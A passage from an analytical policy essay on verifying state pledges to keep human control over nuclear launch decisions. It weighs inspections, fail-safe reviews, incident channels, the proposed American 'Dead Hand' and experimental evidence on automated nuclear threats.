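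| Send a valid test order while the crew does nothing for several hours | No launch signal leaves the transmitter | The program may recognise a test |
| Have a computer write and send an order with valid test codes | The crew accepts it and turns the keys | Nobody at the centre can tell whether a person gave an order |
| Ask which offices hold advance authority | The host provides a list | The centre contains no evidence about it |
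| Seal the console and leave a device that counts launch signals | At the next visit, inspectors learn whether anyone opened the console or sent a signal | They learn nothing before then, and other transmitters are not covered |

The evidence for paragraph 1(b), which requires an act by the crew, is quite good. The measurement, the wiring and the program all support the same conclusion, and a host would have to defeat each of them in a different way. A secret function in the program, for example, could not send a signal through an open switch.

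The inspectors learn almost nothing about compliance with paragraph 1(a), because the crew has to act on valid codes no matter who or what sent them. To learn who can issue an order, inspectors would have to visit the headquarters and the airborne command posts, which governments guard even more closely. They could test a key there in the same way, with a switch that cuts power to the equipment that sends orders. But they could not confirm that the person who turned the key had received the leader's decision rather than a computer's.

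The inspection covers only one console for compliance with paragraph 2, which bans bypasses and stored orders. It does not test compliance with paragraph 4, because the equipment that could select another target after launch is in the missile.

The host would also reveal the centre's layout, its staffing and the crew's speed, though it could ask the crew to respond slowly. This might be tolerable for silos, whose positions a rival already knows, but it would be much harder to accept at a mobile command post that depends on staying hidden.

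### The undeclared path

Every method in this section examines equipment in front of the inspectors, so none can rule out a second route to the missile somewhere else. In the worked example, at least four other centres could launch the same ten missiles. A state could declare all of those and still keep another transmitter in a building the inspectors don't know about.

Inspections at the missile silos would narrow this gap the most. The two states could agree on how many launch inputs each silo may have, route them all into one box and let inspectors seal it. Any extra wire or antenna would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to find out where it led.

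Inspectors' chances of finding a hidden launch path would depend on its purpose. A state that wanted automatic retaliation on a large scale would have to connect many missiles. If it had added a secret receiver to 200 of its 400 silos, inspectors who opened ten silos at random would have less than one chance in 1,000 of finding no receivers. If it had altered only one silo, they would have a 2.5 per cent chance of finding it.

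Silo inspections would also miss a launch path that used the declared inputs. Missiles that accept orders from an aircraft will accept the same signal from any transmitter with the right codes, and a copied code has no physical bulk for inspectors to find. To look for such transmitters, inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, guided by intelligence or by people who had worked on the system. Governments would bargain hard over the number of visits. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

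A state could reduce the kinds of transmitter inspectors have to look for by closing some of its backup channels for launch orders and removing their receivers. But an attacker would also have fewer channels to destroy, so a government that already doubts it could retaliate after a first strike would probably refuse.

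## Evidence a state can offer without inspections

A state that keeps inspectors out of its launch centres can still give its rivals some reason to believe that people control its weapons. It can publish its doctrine, write human control into law, report to foreign experts, let observers watch an exercise, or ask outsiders to look for faults in its command system. But a state that had secretly automated its launches could take several of these steps too, so the value of each step as evidence depends on how reluctant such a state would be to take it.

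### How much a piece of evidence is worth

If every state would publish a certain statement, whether or not it complied, the statement tells its readers nothing. Evidence counts only as far as a violator would be less likely to supply it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, puts this into numbers:

belief afterwards = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × v)

Here p is the probability, before seeing the evidence, that the state is complying, c is the probability that a compliant state would supply the evidence, and v is the probability that a violator would.

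The percentages in this section are invented, because nobody has a record of how states behave after secretly automating their launches. Suppose a rival is 90 per cent sure that a state complies, and that 95 per cent of compliant states and 80 per cent of violators would publish a doctrine of human control. Out of 1,000 such states, 855 compliant ones and 80 violators would publish. Seeing the doctrine raises the rival's belief from 90 per cent to 855/935, or about 91 per cent.

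If 50 per cent of compliant states but only 10 per cent of violators would accept a site visit, then 450 compliant states and 10 violators among the same 1,000 would accept. Accepting would therefore raise confidence that a state is compliant to about 98 per cent before the visitors have seen anything.

A refusal is also evidence. If a state turned down the visit, the probability that it is compliant would fall only to 83 per cent, because many compliant states would also refuse in order to protect secrets. If it published no doctrine, the probability would fall to 69 per cent, since on these numbers nearly every compliant state publishes one. But a state can be silent for other reasons. Israel, for example, has made no pledge of human control, but it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons either.

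Repeating evidence that is easy to produce helps very little. A government that publishes one false statement will probably publish four more, so confidence in a state's compliance should stay near 91 per cent after five statements. It would rise to 96 per cent if a violator decided separately each time whether to lie.

### Doctrine, law and briefings

A more specific doctrine is harder to fake. If a government names the officer who must confirm a warning, its officers and legislators can notice when practice differs from the doctrine. The General Assembly asked for this kind of detail in resolution 80/23.

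A domestic law goes further because it gives an officer grounds to refuse an order and a legislature grounds to ask questions, as section 1638 does in the United States. France has put much of its nuclear safeguards system, the *Contrôle gouvernemental*, into its Defence Code. The code separates the people responsible for the weapons' security from those who would carry out an order, and the government reports to Parliament on how the system works. Breaking such a law would have almost no consequences for the violator in a country whose leader controls the courts and the legislature.

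Officials can also brief other governments on their procedures and answer questions, including about the warning and planning stages, which are the hardest to inspect. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets a minimum for those stages: leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A government could explain how its procedures meet each condition. However, the host chooses the speaker, and could choose an official who sincerely denies that a secret system exists because they have never heard of it.

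### Fail-safe reviews

A *fail-safe review* is a state's own examination of its nuclear command system for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. The term comes from engineering, where a fail-safe machine stops harmlessly when a part breaks. By 1958 the US Air Force had applied the idea to its bombers, which could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. A broken radio would therefore stop the attack.

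Only the United States is publicly known to have carried out comprehensive reviews, according to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a European Leadership Network policy brief. In one, from 1990 to 1992, an independent commission examined whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and whether it would carry out an authorised order reliably and on time. Congress heard the results in a classified briefing. At least one change seems to have followed. In the late 1990s, the Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines.

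Congress ordered another review in its defence act for 2022, citing new threats from cyber operations, space and information warfare. Both sets of reviewers had access to classified information but did not belong to the organisations that run the nuclear forces. The later review ended shortly before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. By October his administration had not publicly discussed the findings, and Berghofer assumed that Congress had not heard them either.

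Rivals therefore know that Congress ordered the review and that semi-independent reviewers carried it out. This is some evidence of human control, because a government hiding an automatic launch system would prefer to keep such reviewers away. A published summary would be stronger evidence. It could name the reviewers, list the systems they were allowed to examine, and state how many of their recommendations the government carried out, without describing any weaknesses.

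These reviewers are also better placed than foreign inspectors to find an undeclared launch path, because they can ask for the complete drawings. The leadership might still hide a path from them, but it would have to deceive people who know the system well and have the right to ask about it.

A review may also miss a breach of the pledge, because reviewers look for launches that the leadership did not intend. If the leadership has deliberately authorised a machine to launch, reviewers could find that everything works as designed. Soviet reviewers might have approved Perimetr for this reason. The terms of reference would need to require reviewers to check whether any weapon can launch without a new act by a person.

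Berghofer wants France and Britain to take the lead. France updated its safeguards in 2024 to address new threats to information systems, and she considers its published rules proof that a state can explain its safeguards without revealing secrets. Britain has no single document of this kind. A little-known defence group appears to audit the vulnerabilities of its deterrent. Ministers have addressed the subject in Parliament only once in recent years, after Lord Browne asked in 2023 whether Britain planned a review like the American one. Berghofer proposed that the two countries describe their safeguards in papers for the 2026 NPT conference, give NATO allies classified briefings, and raise the topic with the United States, Russia and China. The five governments might first need a glossary, because "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Russian or Chinese.

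She does not promise that Russia or China would reciprocate. Some governments without nuclear weapons also fear that such measures will become a substitute for disarmament, and she concedes that the worry has some basis.

AI makes safety reviews more necessary and more difficult. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams lists three assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. She wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews covering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support as well as launch. The review teams would need expertise in both fields, because developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear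 operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The reviews would also have to happen much more often than the American ones, which were about thirty years apart.

### The Rome Declaration

Fail-safe reviews gained wider support on 16 July 2026, when an assembly of Nobel laureates in Rome adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace. More than 200 people attended, including scientists, policymakers and religious leaders. The participants called for reviews of how vulnerable nuclear forces are to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI", along with meaningful human control, longer decision times and better crisis communications. They also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.

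The declaration binds no government. In a treaty, "reckless" would be as open to interpretation as "meaningful", since every state will describe its own use of AI as careful. The request for reviews is more practical because a state can begin one alone. The European Leadership Network suggests what reviewers should test: whether anyone could corrupt the data or the AI's output, whether it is clear who is responsible for each step, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It expects treaty talks to take a long time and thinks states should start on voluntary measures meanwhile.

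### Regular reports and observed exercises

Kimball proposed in September 2026 that military officials in nuclear-armed states should have to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they limit the risks. He also wants independent audits. He does not specify who should receive the reports, but a standing group of experts from each participating state would be well suited to use them. Each year its members could ask which new AI functions the state had added, which office confirms the results, and whether any false alarms had occurred.

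A state can easily falsify a single report, but a series is harder to falsify because each false answer has to fit the earlier ones and whatever foreign intelligence services have seen. New START's detailed data on each base made lying harder in a similar way. Experts who met every year would also learn how their counterparts normally answer, and might notice when a familiar question suddenly got a vague reply.

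The European Leadership Network takes the Vienna Document as a model for handling military exercises. European and North American states adopted it at the end of the Cold War to reduce the risk of conventional war. Under it, they exchange military information, announce major military activities in advance and consult each other when tension rises. A version for AI could start with voluntary exchanges on each state's principles for human control and advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. The notices would mainly keep rivals from mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack.

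Observers could learn more about human control by watching a simulated launch. They might see that the console does nothing while the crew sits still, or what happens when one officer refuses to turn a key. The host could stage all of this, more easily if it chose the crew and the day. But a state that had removed people from its launch procedure would have to keep trained crews for the demonstration, and those crews would know it was staged.

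### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have begun with a less demanding step. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue that would let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The White House announced the result on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Under both, the two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

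Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA were mostly thinking of accidents outside the nuclear forces. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said both leaders should quickly be told of an incident in nuclear command and control.

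The security scholar Erica Lonergan assessed the arrangement in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), published on 6 November, two weeks before the leaders met again. She argues that it is not arms control, because it would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. She prefers to judge it as a confidence-building measure, which could make the two rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. In her account, both governments want the military advantages of AI but worry about its influence on decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's leaders also see AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule, so the two sides may be thinking of different incidents.

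In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

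Trump and Xi reached their understanding about humans in military decisions orally in Shenzhen on 19 November, and no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump told reporters the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would start. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. None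 of these accounts mentions a threshold for alerts or an office to receive them. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump and Xi promised in their declaration with Putin also has no date, according to The Korea Times.

Joining the channel is very weak evidence of human control, because a state with an automatic launch system would have at least as much reason to want a way to explain an accident. The channel could become more informative once the two sides use it. If China reported a fault that American satellites had already noticed, the United States would learn something about China's candour, and it would learn more if China reported one that nobody else had noticed. The channel might also stop a war that began with a software error, which is a good reason to build it regardless of what it reveals about compliance.

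### What others learn without asking

Foreign governments also gather evidence that a state never meant to give them. Intelligence services intercept communications and recruit officials. Legislatures publish budgets, and contractors announce sales and advertise for engineers. People who have worked on secret systems sometimes defect or talk after they retire. A violator cannot block such evidence simply by refusing, the way it can block a site visit.

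The Soviet Perimetr system shows how slowly this evidence can emerge. It entered service in the mid-1980s, but Blair described it publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russians who knew about it had told him. Rivals also learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector. Budgets would be little help, because an automatic launch device could cost too little to show up in them.

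The absence of leaks is stronger evidence of compliance in an open country than in a closed one. Suppose a violation has a 30 per cent chance of becoming public within ten years in a country with a free press and an inquisitive legislature, and a 5 per cent chance in a country without them. If nothing comes out in ten years, a rival that was initially 90 per cent confident that each country was complying should become about 93 per cent confident in the open country, but its confidence in the closed one should hardly change. China and Russia would therefore have to deliberately offer more evidence than the United States to earn the same confidence.

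Spies may also discover a violation that their government cannot prove without exposing them. Its officers could still use the intelligence to adjust their own plans, but other countries would have to accept the claim without seeing the evidence.

### Ranking the measures

The table shows the result of the test for each measure, starting from the same 90 per cent. The numbers are again invented, so only the order of the measures is worth debating.

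| Measure | Compliant states that would supply it | Violators that would | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit, for comparison | 50% | 10% | 98% |
| Fail-safe review by outsiders, with a published summary | 60% | 20% | 96% |
| Detailed yearly reports to an expert group | 70% | 35% | 95% |
| Observed exercise | 70% | 45% | 93% |
| Domestic law | 90% | 60% | 93% |
| Briefing on procedures | 80% | 60% | 92% |
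| Published doctrine | 95% | 80% | 91% |
| Incident channel | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Fail-safe reviews are the strongest evidence a state can offer without inspections because a state violating its commitment would have to give knowledgeable reviewers access to its command system or appoint reviewers who would stay quiet. If the military reviewed itself and published only a favourable conclusion, the review would be no stronger as evidence than doctrine. Domestic law is the hardest to rank because its strength as evidence depends so much on the country.

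An independent review and yearly reports would together raise a rival's belief to about 98 per cent, as much as agreeing to a site visit, if a violator's decisions about the two were unrelated. But a government that had deceived its reviewers could use the same story in its reports, so the true figure is between 96 and 98 per cent. A more suspicious rival that started at 50 per cent would reach only 54 per cent after reading the doctrine and 75 per cent after the review.

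### Whether openness helps attackers

Military officers have a serious objection to disclosing such evidence. Describing the safeguards against unauthorised launch also reveals what could prevent an authorised one. For example, if an adversary learns that a submarine crew cannot fire without a code from shore, it knows that destroying the offices that hold the code might stop the submarine from retaliating. A list of faults found in a review would be even more useful to an adversary.

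Berghofer replies that states can describe the principles of their safeguards and keep the details secret, as France does. Cryptographers similarly hold that a good lock should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works and lacks only the key. A government can announce that its missiles have coded locks without revealing who holds the codes or how they reach the crews. It can also wait to publish a review's findings until engineers have corrected the faults, as software companies commonly do with security holes. A review makes the weapons safer even if the government publishes nothing, because its own experts may find a weakness before an enemy does.

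These replies work well for locks and software faults, which engineers can fix. They work less well for the location of a command post or the few minutes an order takes to arrive, which an attacker could exploit even if everything worked perfectly. Leaving such facts out of a report protects the state but makes the report easier for a violator to fake. A government could give the fuller version to a small group of foreign experts in confidence, but experts from a rival state would report what they heard to their own military. Briefing allies would be less risky, but they are not usually the states that need convincing.

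## Why a state might keep the pledge, break it or pretend to break it

The more a state wants to cheat, the more evidence a rival should demand. A published doctrine may be enough if no leader would want a computer that can start a nuclear war, but if some leaders would, even an independent review may leave too much doubt. The sceptic's last two premises are that some states gain by breaking the pledge and that a pledge nobody can check is worth little.

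### Leaders who want to keep the decision

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the best case that states will keep the pledge without outside enforcement. Politicians usually trust their own judgement, and a president who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice is very unlikely to let one decide whether to start a nuclear war. Voters would punish an elected leader for proposing it, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up such decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily in 2024 because neither would have considered letting AI make the decision.

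Chris McGuire said on the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI* that he suggested a statement against AI in nuclear decision-making while at the White House in mid-2021. He recalled that Defense Department officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing.

Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear decisions than in conventional war. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen beforehand, whereas in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces had to find and strike more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. AI Frontiers cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret project.

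A state that automates its launches also endangers itself, because a program that misidentifies sunlight as an attack and launches missiles would bring retaliation on the country that built it. This gives leaders a reason to keep the pledge that they did not have with limits on missile numbers, since a hidden missile does its owner no harm.

The self-interest argument is weaker for a leader who expects to be dead or cut off when the decision comes, because he could not make it anyway. Perimetr was built for that case, and Russia appears to have kept it. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty", and one of his predecessors said in 2018 that engineers had improved it. North Korea has been more explicit in public. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces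 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system, but does not specify whether officers or a machine would launch it.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States consider a more capable version of Perimetr, which is nicknamed "Dead Hand". Missiles from submarines can arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time of land-based ones, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes to respond. They argue that if a president would have too little time to decide during an attack, he should choose the response to each kind of attack beforehand. AI would then detect the attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. Perimetr waited until it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, but this system would act on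 its own assessment of the incoming missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three other options. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many deaths before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they called antithetical to American values. Or it could put missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they had just as little time to respond and a reason to negotiate, but the plan would fail if one rival refused. They did not insist on AI, and mainly complained that existing plans ignored the shrinking time to respond. They also wrote that Russia and China "are not constrained by the same moral dilemmas" as Americans, which would mean that a pledge restrained only one side.

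Five years later, they described the design in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show him the response he had chosen for the attack most like the one it had detected. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response by itself. Several differently designed algorithms would have to reach the same assessment each time, and a person would step in if they did not. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary he had done so.

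The best argument for this design is that it uses human judgement when that judgement is likely to be good. At present, a president who has never practised must decide in under ten minutes, probably while aides are moving him to a bunker. A choice made calmly in peacetime with advisers could well be wiser. But he can only choose in advance how to respond to a real attack, and cannot judge whether a particular warning is real, as Petrov had to.

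The design would also test the wording of any pledge. In manual mode, the system would comply with every existing pledge to leave the decision to humans. In automatic mode, it would rely on a stored order, which most of those pledges do not clearly rule out. The reversal time would be the time it takes to turn a switch. The sample clause would ban the system in either mode, because the equipment can transmit a stored order without a new human act.

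### Is there a cheaper way to guarantee retaliation?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the main reply in *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019). He argued that a country that is sure it can retaliate after an attack does not need to respond within minutes, and he thought the United States had that assurance. He also pointed out that developers would have to train the warning system entirely on simulated data. Field notes that Lowther and McGiffin had already answered his first point by saying that a second strike means a country has suffered a first one. That is true, but an automatic response would not stop warheads already in flight either, and could only make the threat of retaliation more certain.

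O'Brien disputes that the new weapons leave leaders less time to decide (*Whither Skynet?*, 2019). Russia's Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile but slower over a long flight, so leaders would know that an attack was coming, though not exactly where it would land. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could surprise Washington, but that was already true in the Cold War. AI Frontiers counts gliders as a cause of shorter decision times because radars detect them late. Both can be right, since satellites detect the heat of the launch and radars have to track the glider afterwards.

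O'Brien also objects that the system would have to act on missing or misleading data, because an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and destroy some of them once it began. If its designers made it tolerate such data, it might not respond to a real attack. He prefers mobile command posts, submarines carrying written orders for use if the government is destroyed, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. These measures are affordable and keep a person in charge.

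O'Brien's argument is the stronger one for the United States, whose missile submarines are very hard to find. It does not apply to a state with few weapons and a leadership that an enemy could kill in one strike. Such a state might be unable to afford the alternatives, and its leader, like the Soviet leaders, may distrust his officers too much to delegate.

### An experiment on automated threats

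A state might also automate its launches to frighten other states. Political scientists compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, because only the other driver can still avoid the crash. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The prospect of suicide would not deter a computer, so handing it the launch decision might work like throwing away the wheel.

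*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this on British citizens and members of parliament (MPs). The scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

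In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announced that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed his order, and in the automated one the system was switched on. People then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

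The first study had 800 citizens, each of whom saw one of the two threats. The second, with about 1,060, used milder wording and left out the statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The third used the milder wording on 117 MPs, who saw both threats in random order because there were too few to divide into groups.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
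|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, no significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Slightly higher, but not significant | Support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, no significant difference |

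The citizens found the automated threat more believable in both studies but were clearly more willing to back down in only one. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for yielding to a machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

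The effect on MPs is also smaller than it first appears. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs, and it comes from reducing a seven-point scale to support or no support. On the full scale, the average moved by only 0.18 of a point. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a comparison that the published article leaves to its appendix. Everyone had read a vague warning from Putin, with no mention of nuclear weapons, before seeing either nuclear threat. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Most of the gain in credibility therefore came from making the threat explicit.

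Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for general readers, reports that automation made citizens over 13 points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. In the paper, the first study's figure for that question is 12.3 points, and "over thirteen" refers to the risk of an accident. The article's number may come from the second study, which had more than 1,000 participants.

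Between 42 and 47 per cent of citizens in the first study still wanted Britain to defy the threat. Automation also did not make them significantly more afraid of Russia or more willing to pay for defence, so a state that used it might face less of a backlash than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected. But these are questionnaire answers about one crisis in one country, and few MPs are nuclear experts. The biggest limitation is that participants read that the automated system existed, whereas a government in a real crisis would have to decide whether to believe that it did.

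### Claiming a machine that does not exist

A leader who wants to use an automated system for coercion has to announce it, because a secret one frightens nobody. Dr Strangelove makes this complaint about the Soviet doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film. But if the announcement is enough to frighten adversaries, the state doesn't need the system. It could claim to have handed control of its launches to AI and gain the same leverage without the risk that a faulty program starts a war.

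If a state falsely claimed to have given a machine control over nuclear use, its rivals could not easily expose the lie. Schwartz and Horowitz expect no state to share the source code of such a system, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Intercepted messages or a spy might reveal the truth, but the claim can deter rivals without fully convincing them. A government that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the machine is real may still decide not to risk an attack.

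A state that really had automated its launches would face the opposite problem, because its rivals would suspect a bluff. It could invite foreign experts to watch a console fire without a crew, but they would still wonder whether someone could stop it. To rule that out, they would have to show that the system had no hidden off switch, which is as hard as showing that a compliant state has no hidden launch path. Outsiders may therefore be unable to verify either that a human controls the weapons or that no human does.

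The possibility of bluffing also gives a compliant state a reason to refuse inspections. If inspectors have confirmed that its consoles do nothing until two officers turn their keys, a later claim that AI has taken over will be less convincing. A leader who may want to make that claim in a future crisis would prefer to keep rivals uncertain.

Bluffing is risky, however. A leader caught lying would struggle more to make the next threat believable. A rival that believed the claim might try to disable the supposed machine or build a real one of its own.

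### When cheating pays

The usual condition for deterring a violation is:

p × C > G

Here p is the chance that others detect the violation, C is what the violator loses if they do, and G is what the violator gains. If a state would lose 100 units by being detected, and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the pledge deters any violation worth less than 10 units. Coe and Vaynman's model is a more detailed version of the same idea.

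For automated launch, G has to include the danger to the violator. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a one-in-a-million chance each day of launching by mistake. Over 30 years, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 1.1 per cent, which is a terrible risk for a country that expects peace. If the country can already retaliate after an attack, it gains almost nothing from automating launch. G is then negative, and the state will keep the pledge even if p is zero. This self-interest argument probably applies to the United States, Britain and France most of the time.

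If the same system ran for two weeks in a crisis, the risk of a mistaken launch would be about 1 in 71,000 at the same daily rate. The true rate would presumably be higher, because sensors would have more aircraft, missiles and jamming to misread, but a leader who expects an attack within days may accept the risk. The gain is also much larger in a crisis, since automatic retaliation might persuade the enemy that killing the leader would achieve nothing.

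Penalties are also weakest in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz propose that governments announce in advance that they will impose costs, such as economic sanctions, on any state they find developing these systems. Sanctions could influence a government deciding whether to begin a ten-year project, but they would do little to deter a leader who thinks he may die within days, or a country already under heavy sanctions. The threat therefore has to work before the crisis, while engineers are building the equipment, which again favours a ban on possession.

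Coercion is different because the violator announces the violation. p is therefore 1 even without inspectors, so the leverage must be worth more than the full penalty. Judging by the experiment, the leverage is modest, and most leaders would do better with an ordinary threat. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about a leader who is losing a conventional war and ready to gamble.

Governments can also reduce G. A state that makes its own forces harder to destroy has less reason to automate them. It can also give a rival less reason to automate by making that rival feel safer, though this is politically harder. According to Lowther and McGiffin, the United States did something like this after it learned of Perimetr, by signaling in its nuclear doctrine that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, the signal made Perimetr less necessary, but the episode also suggests that the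 Soviet Union gained something by building it.

The fourth premise is therefore true of some states some of the time. An insecure state has a reason to build an automatic system in peacetime and a stronger reason to switch it on in a crisis, when others have the least time to notice.

### What an unchecked pledge is worth

Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on President Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the 2024 statement with China an agreement, but that both governments had at least shown the same intent. In American arms control diplomacy with China, it counts as a success when both governments include the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. Vaddi thinks a real agreement would require each side to understand how the other's military uses AI, which both keep secret.

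Even so, diplomats can build on a shared sentence. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states, and Kimball calls the growing consensus on human judgement "the best we have, for now". Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding ban on automated launch even though they think compliance may be impossible to verify. A formal commitment would give a violation more serious consequences, and they would require each party to write it into domestic law. A country can pass such a law without a treaty, which is consistent with Lin's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* for limits that states impose on themselves.

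A ban would also discourage bluffing. A signatory that threatened others with an automated system would be declaring itself in breach, and it would face the political consequences whether or not the system existed. This effect doesn't depend on inspectors, so the fifth premise is too strong as it stands.

The first argument against an unchecked pledge is that it could give false reassurance. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Scharre described how American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were in the loop, but they did not understand what the automation was doing, and in his view the machine was in control. Sarah Mineiro, who argued for more AI in nuclear command, excluded the automated release of weapons "with humans not on the loop". Taken literally, that would still let a machine launch weapons by itself while a person watched, so two governments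 could both promise human control and mean different things.

An article in War on the Rocks objects that a rule requiring people in the loop does not measure safety. It recommends the approach of civil nuclear regulators, who estimate the probability of an accident and require operators to keep it below a limit. A military would estimate and limit the probability of an accidental launch for each combination of AI and other systems. This is a better goal than counting people, since an exhausted officer who approves everything adds no safety. But a rival would find this promise even harder to check, because the estimate would depend on secret test data and on assumptions about crises that have never happened.

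The other objection is that an honest state would keep the pledge while a dishonest rival secretly built an automatic system. The honest state would lose much only if automatic launch offered a large advantage to a state with secure forces. The greater danger for such a state is the one Heritage warned about, that it trusts its rival's promise and neglects its defences.

A government can sign the pledge without fully trusting the other signatories. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries to use war games now to practise judging whether an automated nuclear threat is real and responding to it. This would help them deal with a state that breaks the pledge or one that pretends to, and they could do it without withdrawing from the pledge themselves.
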